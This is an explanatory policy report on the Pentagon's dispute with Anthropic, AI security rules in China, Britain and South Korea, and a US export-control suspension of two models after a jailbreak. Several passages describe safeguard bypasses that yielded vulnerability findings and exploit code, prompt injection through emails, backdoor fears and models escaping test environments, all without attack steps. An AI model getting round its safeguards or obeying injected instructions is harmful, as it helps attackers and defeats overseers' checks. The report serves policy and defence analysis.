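The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. The law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and a commander can't pause an operation to ask a company what its terms mean. Michael said Anthropic had offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time, which he took as a demand for a role in military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

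The Pentagon also made a technical argument in Michael's memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain backdoors.

Anthropic replied that its limits came from testing. It considered Claude too unreliable to choose human targets. It also argued that existing law does not address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records, shopping histories and social media posts, then use AI to combine them into a file on every resident at little cost. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

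The technical argument failed in the California court. Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The two limits were also only contract terms with no technical enforcement, so they could not have switched anything off.

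A model's trained refusals are different because they can interrupt a user's work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, so they could find most such refusals in advance, but they might miss one that only an unusual situation would trigger.

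### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban for all agencies; Hegseth's ban for contractors | None |
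| First ruling | Paused the measures | Refused a pause, April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" sabotages a system, and Lin found no evidence of one. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him, because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

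The Washington court reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference, since the 2018 act covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, whether or not that person is an adversary.

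Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain but block the wider bans on its use by other agencies and in contractors' private business. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

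### A risk the government kept using

The government kept using Anthropic's best hacking model while government lawyers defended the designation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview despite the blacklist. In May, the Pentagon was deploying Mythos to find flaws in its software while still planning to phase out Anthropic's products, according to Business Today's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber model* (2026). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that civilian agencies also wanted the model but were waiting for White House guidance.

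Parts of the NSA then lost access in June to the newer Mythos 5, a tool for the agency's work defending government networks. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the loss to the White House's restrictions on the model that month, so the supply chain designation did not directly cause it.

The Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September, its technology chief said (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government could replace this supplier in about seven months, which weakens the claim that Anthropic's terms held the military hostage. It also suggests that one company's refusal can do little to prevent a use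 that its competitors will accept.

### Security for the buyer, limits on the buyer

A government can consistently want strong protection from attackers and few limits on its own conduct. An army, for example, doesn't want spies to steal its model or a supplier's policy to override its orders. But misuse protection is supposed to guard against harmful users, and a government can be one. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the only limits are the law and the officials who enforce it inside the government. The EU's AI Act would not add limits for European militaries, because it excludes defence.

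Dropping Anthropic's two limits matters less in practice than the publicity suggests, because the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The limits still mattered for uses that were legal but that Anthropic considered dangerous, and they gave an employee who saw a violation something definite to report.

The designation may do more damage to security rules. A supply chain warning helps other buyers, who can't inspect a model themselves. If officials also apply the label to a company with a Top Secret clearance after a dispute over contract terms, buyers learn less from it. Developers learn that keeping a safeguard the government dislikes can cost them far more than one contract. Anthropic put its lost business in the billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's warning that other American companies could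 be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security turns part of the Pentagon's position into general policy. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on. They must also buy from several vendors. The memorandum rules out unlawful surveillance of Americans but not lawful mass surveillance, so its promise is narrower than the one Anthropic wanted.

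The approval rule guards against tampering by a hostile insider at the vendor, as well as against the vendor changing its mind. But a developer that discovers a serious jailbreak in a model the military is using will also need the government's permission before replacing it with a safer one.

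## What do China, Britain and South Korea require?

Of the three countries, only China requires companies to test a chatbot and file it with the state before the public can use it. The tests mostly cover what the chatbot writes, not how well it withstands attacks. Britain has a detailed guide to resisting attacks, but companies don't have to follow it. South Korea has a binding law with safety duties for the very largest models, but the fines are small and the government has postponed them.

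### Filing a chatbot in China

China has no single AI law, although the government said in November 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The main rules for chatbots are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so the rules would not cover a test agent that escaped from a laboratory.

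Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a general chatbot. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and a chatbot open to everybody is likely to qualify. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the start-up has to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and separately file its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

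If the start-up instead builds its chatbot on another company's filed model through a programming interface, it only has to register with the local office. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 applications had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Each product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

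The provider has more duties after launch. Article 9 makes it responsible for the chatbot's output as a producer of online content, so it has a strong reason to block anything doubtful. If it finds illegal output, it must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the chatbot for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records and report that too. This last duty protects against misuse for fraud and hacking as well as forbidden speech, but it applies only once the provider discovers the misuse.

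The Interim Measures mostly leave penalties to other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order a correction, and in serious cases suspend the service. For a start-up with only one product, a suspension could be worse than a fine. Regulators can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

These rules fit open-weight models poorly. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to file the chatbot. But the rules regulate services to the mainland public, so they don't protect people abroad who download the same weights.

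### The tests in numbers

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out what a security assessment should check. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with its filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

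The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copying protected work, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. It writes another 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and updates all three sets at least once a month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, which it updates weekly.

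| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
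| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so it has to give acceptable answers on political topics rather than avoid them.

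The company writes the questions itself, and the standard doesn't specify how hard they must be. With a sample of 300, a model can also pass by chance. A model whose true refusal rate on forbidden questions is 94% falls short of the standard but would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

A 95% refusal rate is also weak protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. That risk may be tolerable for an offensive joke but not for help with a weapon, yet the standard applies the same pass mark to both.

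### Political control and attack resistance

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters used "security" in their English title. Its translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because they found that the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

None of the 31 risks is an attack on the model. Three are plainly political: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harming the national interest or the country's image, and promoting separatism. Two others, "false and harmful information" and other content prohibited by law, can easily be political. The minimum numbers of questions give a rough idea of the balance between political and other risks.

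| Subject of the questions | Minimum number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The three plainly political risks | 150 | 13% |
| The two that can be political | 100 | 9% |
| Terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity | 150 | 13% |
| Discrimination | 450 | 40% |
| Everything else, such as privacy, copyright and accuracy | 280 | 25% |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. Political control therefore accounts for roughly an eighth to a fifth of the required questions. It has a larger share of the keyword list, which needs at least 200 entries for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for privacy or copyright. Political control also extends to the training data, since developers must filter the same content out of it. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*,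 a translation of a draft of the companion standard on training data, notes that the draft's definition of security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Elsewhere, the national standard requires providers to protect against attacks by monitoring user input for injection attacks and attempts to steal data, checking the model for hidden backdoors, auditing their code, and separating the computers that train the model from those that run it. The assessor checks most of this by reading documents and logs. The provider must show that it has a system for detecting attacks, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test that system by attacking the model. The standard doesn't mention model weights, and it doesn't list hacking or weapons among its risks, although a request for malware would presumably count as a request for prohibited content.

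Enforcement has a similar emphasis. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a national campaign in which officials removed 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The published targets included false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to children, but not hacking. Some of these are serious harms by any country's standards, and Western rules on frontier models largely don't cover face-swapping fraud.

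### The Cybersecurity Law and what may follow

China amended its Cybersecurity Law effective January 1, 2026, and the new Article 20 is the first in that law to deal with AI. The article is mostly about state support for AI. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) lists backing for research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and encouragement to use AI to defend against attacks. National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) adds that the amendment calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and security oversight, but describes these provisions as principles. They don't specify how secure a developer's model has to be.

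The higher fines probably matter more, because the Interim Measures refer to this law for penalties, though a large AI company could easily pay even the new maximums. The maximum for an ordinary network operator that fails to protect its systems rose from RMB 100,000 to RMB 2 million (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million (about $1.43 million) if the consequences are especially grave.

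Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. TC260, the technical committee behind the national standard, also publishes a general guide to AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the 2025 version had an "unwavering focus" on content but also covered newer concerns, such as the spread of open-source models. The September 2026 version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), covers much more of what security specialists worry about. It warns of injection attacks, poisoned data, stolen weights and AI that lets unskilled people carry out complex hacking. It also mentions models that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems, and safeguards that users can remove from open-source models.

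The framework is guidance, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it. But Chinese regulators have turned technical documents into standards before, and the standard on generative AI developed from a 2024 document. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as a move beyond the earlier focus on filing, content and data. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark for problems including data leaks. If the filing process came to include a test with real attacks, China would have a compulsory security test before launch, which neither Britain nor the United States has.

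### Britain's voluntary code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is almost entirely about attacks. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and divide the work between the developer that makes the model, the "system operator" that deploys it and the people who control the data.

Suppose a housing association wants an assistant to read tenants' emails and book repairs. The developer tests the model's security before handing it over and publishes a digital fingerprint of its files, so the association can check that nobody has tampered with them. The developer also records where it got any public training data, because someone may discover only years later that a website was poisoned.

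The association gives the assistant only the permissions it needs. If the assistant can book a plumber but can't issue refunds, an instruction hidden in a tenant's email can't make it send money to a thief. The association also keeps logs, plans for incidents and tests the system before using it. When it retires the assistant, it securely deletes the relevant data.

The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, though both are voluntary. It requires security testing but only recommends using independent testers. Developers "shall" put "proportionate protections" around confidential weights, but the code doesn't specify which attackers these must stop. The word "adequate" in the EU's AI Act leaves the same gap. Operators can also consider cost and how much risk they will accept when choosing their defences.

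The code covers misuse only briefly. Developers and operators should tell users which uses are prohibited, and operators must give guidance on appropriate use. A developer could apparently follow the whole code and still sell a model that writes malware for any customer who asks. The Chinese standard would at least make that developer monitor for illegal requests, but it requires much less on permissions, independent testing and retiring systems.

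In the government's consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, although they were not a random sample. The code can also spread through contracts, because it recommends that companies check whether their suppliers follow it.

### From British code to European standard

Britain always intended the code to become an international standard, and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards body with members from around the world. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* lists the two planned documents, a technical specification (TS 104 223) and a guide to applying it (TR 104 128). ETSI published the specification in the spring of 2025, then turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026.

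A full European Standard has more weight than a specification, because national standards bodies across Europe vote on it and adopt it as their own. It is still voluntary, and following it doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for that law. A British firm that follows EN 304 223 will have done much of the work that Article 15 requires, but it must still show that it meets the article.

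### Testing by agreement

For frontier models, Britain still relies on the AI Security Institute's voluntary agreements with developers. Developers may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them, but any developer could legally refuse access at any time.

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. No government bill to make testing compulsory has followed. The closest candidate is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government may add protections against AI risks. As introduced in November 2025, the bill covered essential services, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. An amendment could extend those powers to AI developers, but until there is a text, it is unclear whether it would require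 testing, protection of weights or only incident reports.

Other British laws still apply. If a chatbot leaks personal data because its operator neglected security, the data protection regulator can fine the operator. A developer whose weights are stolen faces no such penalty unless the theft also exposes personal data or involves a breach of some other duty.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed a general AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties for companies. It applies to foreign companies whose AI affects South Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

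Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. Under the decree that implements the law, they apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses broad and serious risks to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

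The law covers only models that meet all of these conditions, and when it took effect, officials said they knew of none, Korean or foreign, that did. A high threshold spares South Korea's developers from the requirements while they try to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. But relying on compute to identify dangerous models is an even bigger problem in South Korea than in the EU, because the ministry lacks the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model that turns out to be very good at hacking.

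Article 32 also leaves open what "safety" includes. A sensible risk assessment would cover jailbreaks and theft of the weights, but the article mentions neither and sets no pass marks. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the law, like the EU's, defines by its use in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies in those fields need a risk management plan, human supervision and records of their safety measures. Neither group of companies needs the ministry's approval before launch.

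The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that breaches Article 32 only if it has investigated and ordered the developer to correct the problem, and the developer ignores the order. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would collect no fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The earliest date for a fine is therefore late January 2027.

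A grace period makes sense for a new law with vague duties because small companies need time to learn what the ministry expects. The grace period matters less for the largest developers, which already do most of this work for the EU and California. For them, the South Korean law mainly means that another government receives a report and can ask questions about it.

| | China | Britain | South Korea |
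|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | Any developer or operator that chooses to follow the code | Developers of the largest models; companies using AI in high-impact fields |
| Checks before launch | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion | Testing by the company; AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Risk assessment by the company, without official approval |
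| Checks after launch | Monitoring, inspections and new assessments after major updates | Monitoring and new tests after major updates, all voluntary | Monitoring by the company; investigations by the ministry, limited during the grace period |
| Attack resistance | Required in general terms; assessors mostly check documents | The main subject of the code | Implied by the duty to reduce risks |
| Misuse protection | Content tests and a duty to act against illegal use | Almost none in the code; AI Security Institute tests for it by agreement | Implied for the largest models |
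| Penalty | Suspension of the service; fines of up to RMB 2 million for most operators and RMB 10 million for critical infrastructure | None under the code | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |

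## What happened when the US government took a deployed model offline?

No American law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control powers to require a licence for two models that people were already using, and their developer, Anthropic, switched them off worldwide for more than two weeks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as the first use of such powers against an AI model.

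### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations on June 9. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. Its own staff, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). However, CNAS reports that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

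By June 12, researchers at Amazon had also found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and the Wall Street Journal wrote that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, would not confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

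At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that the letter ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

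CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were American. A nationality rule makes little sense as a defence against misuse, because it would cut off a nurse in Toronto and leave an American criminal with access. It better addresses the stated fear of foreign spies, although a spy can use an American's account.

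Accounts of the hours before the letter differ. CNAS writes that Commerce acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable the model. Anthropic's statement that evening mentions no earlier request to do so. On June 18, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether anyone had first invited the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily.

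On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reports. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, with public access returning the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners in Project Glasswing, the programme for defenders.

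Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time. It would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply people and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of this the government had demanded in return for lifting the order.

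### What did the bypass unlock?

Officials feared that the bypass gave people the hacking ability that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If anyone could get the same help from Fable 5, there would be little point in restricting Mythos 5 to trusted organisations.

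Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced nothing beyond the abilities of weaker models. When it gave weaker models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique is not dangerous. If a researcher tries a bypass only on easy flaws, a weaker model can find the same flaws. A better test would use the technique to look for flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't describe such a test.

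The government told outsiders even less, publishing neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Kessler told Congress that Commerce had evaluated the risks, and that such evaluation was a job for CAISI, the department's testing centre. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order, though they could still have considered the remaining risk too high for such a capable model.

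It is also uncertain how much CAISI contributed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis over Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies.

In late July, FAR.AI, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, reported how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. An attacker could defeat the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran these tests after Anthropic had improved its safeguards, so they don't show how strong the June 9 version was.

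### The safety margin and its cost

The dispute partly depends on what Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same help.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power station | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; finding flaws that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
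| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging; repairing a known flaw; reading security logs | Allow, though some requests will be blocked by mistake |

Anthropic blocks some probably innocent requests as a precaution. This safety margin mostly overlaps with the third category and extends into the fourth, and it affects how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose somebody wants Fable 5's help in attacking a bank. A minor jailbreak might get it to point out a flaw in the bank's software that an ordinary scanner would also find. The classifier should have blocked the request, but the attacker has gained almost nothing. A narrow harmful jailbreak might produce a working exploit for one kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak could get the attacker help with the whole operation, from breaking in to stealing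 the data and hiding the evidence.

Anthropic called the Amazon finding "narrow" on June 12 and placed it in the less serious "minor" category on June 30. It had described the vulnerabilities themselves as minor from the start.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier added little protection against the use that had alarmed the government.

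The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic has not said how many, but the number can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a wider margin catches the last malicious request but doubles the rate of false alarms, it blocks another 10,000 harmless requests to stop one more attack. That may be worthwhile if the attack would shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

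### Measuring severity

In June, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the combined scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

Assessors score capability gain first because a zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, regardless of the other three scores. They measure it against the tools that exist at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique also scores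 zero because weaker models could do the same work.

If the government was right that the technique gave access to unique hacking ability, the capability gain would be high and the scale's other criteria would apply. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. The Amazon researchers found several vulnerabilities, so their technique would score above zero, and higher if it also worked for other kinds of attack. Ease of weaponization depends on how much work remains for someone who already knows the technique. Fable 5 wrote exploit code for only one of the flaws, which suggests a fairly low score.

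Discoverability is harder to judge. The researchers found the technique within three days of the release, so others might have found it quickly too. But a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores low under the draft, which would favour Anthropic here.

Assessors can set the level higher than the combined score, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, but they can't set it lower.

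One problem with the scale is that capability gain depends on what competitors sell. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could fall to CJS-0 even though the public was in more danger than before. A developer can reasonably use this measure to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a government also has to consider the rival's model.

Another problem is who scores jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for fixing them. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA reproduce a reported attack, try it on other companies' models, grade it and choose a response, ranging from a software fix to cutting off public access. Unlike Anthropic's scale,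 the CNAS scale includes a criterion for whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out alone.

On November 10, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of use. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, so the proposal may be a later version of the same work. Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft in late November, and no final version has appeared under that name.

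### When is access an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in his letter. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let officials require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

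Officials impose such a requirement by privately notifying one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Just Security explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

Kessler said these letters, unlike licence applications, don't need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments. The four House members asked whether Commerce had skipped different steps, the public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

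The most novel legal step was treating remote access as an export. If an engineer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce authority over remote access, which implies that Commerce didn't already have it.

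Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology either. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights. Weights are more like an ordinary export because a foreign buyer who receives the file can keep it.

If Commerce's new interpretation is correct, it could apply to much more than frontier models. An Ohio company that sells an online tool for finding software flaws might need a licence to serve customers in Germany. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower interpretation, in which Commerce was trying to control dangerous hacking output rather than claim authority over AI models in general.

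No court has decided which interpretation is right. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Commerce can therefore try the same approach again without a ruling against it.

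### Was the recall justified?

The strongest criticism is that Commerce had published no standard for Anthropic to meet. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any frontier model, because none can prevent every jailbreak. The House members wanted to know what evidence Commerce required, whether it had tested other companies' models in the same way, and what Anthropic had to do to have the order lifted. Officials who don't know what they are looking for will find it safest to refuse a public release, and Ball argues that the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with one.

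At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a requirement set by private letter still regulates the company that receives it, and other companies can't prepare for it.

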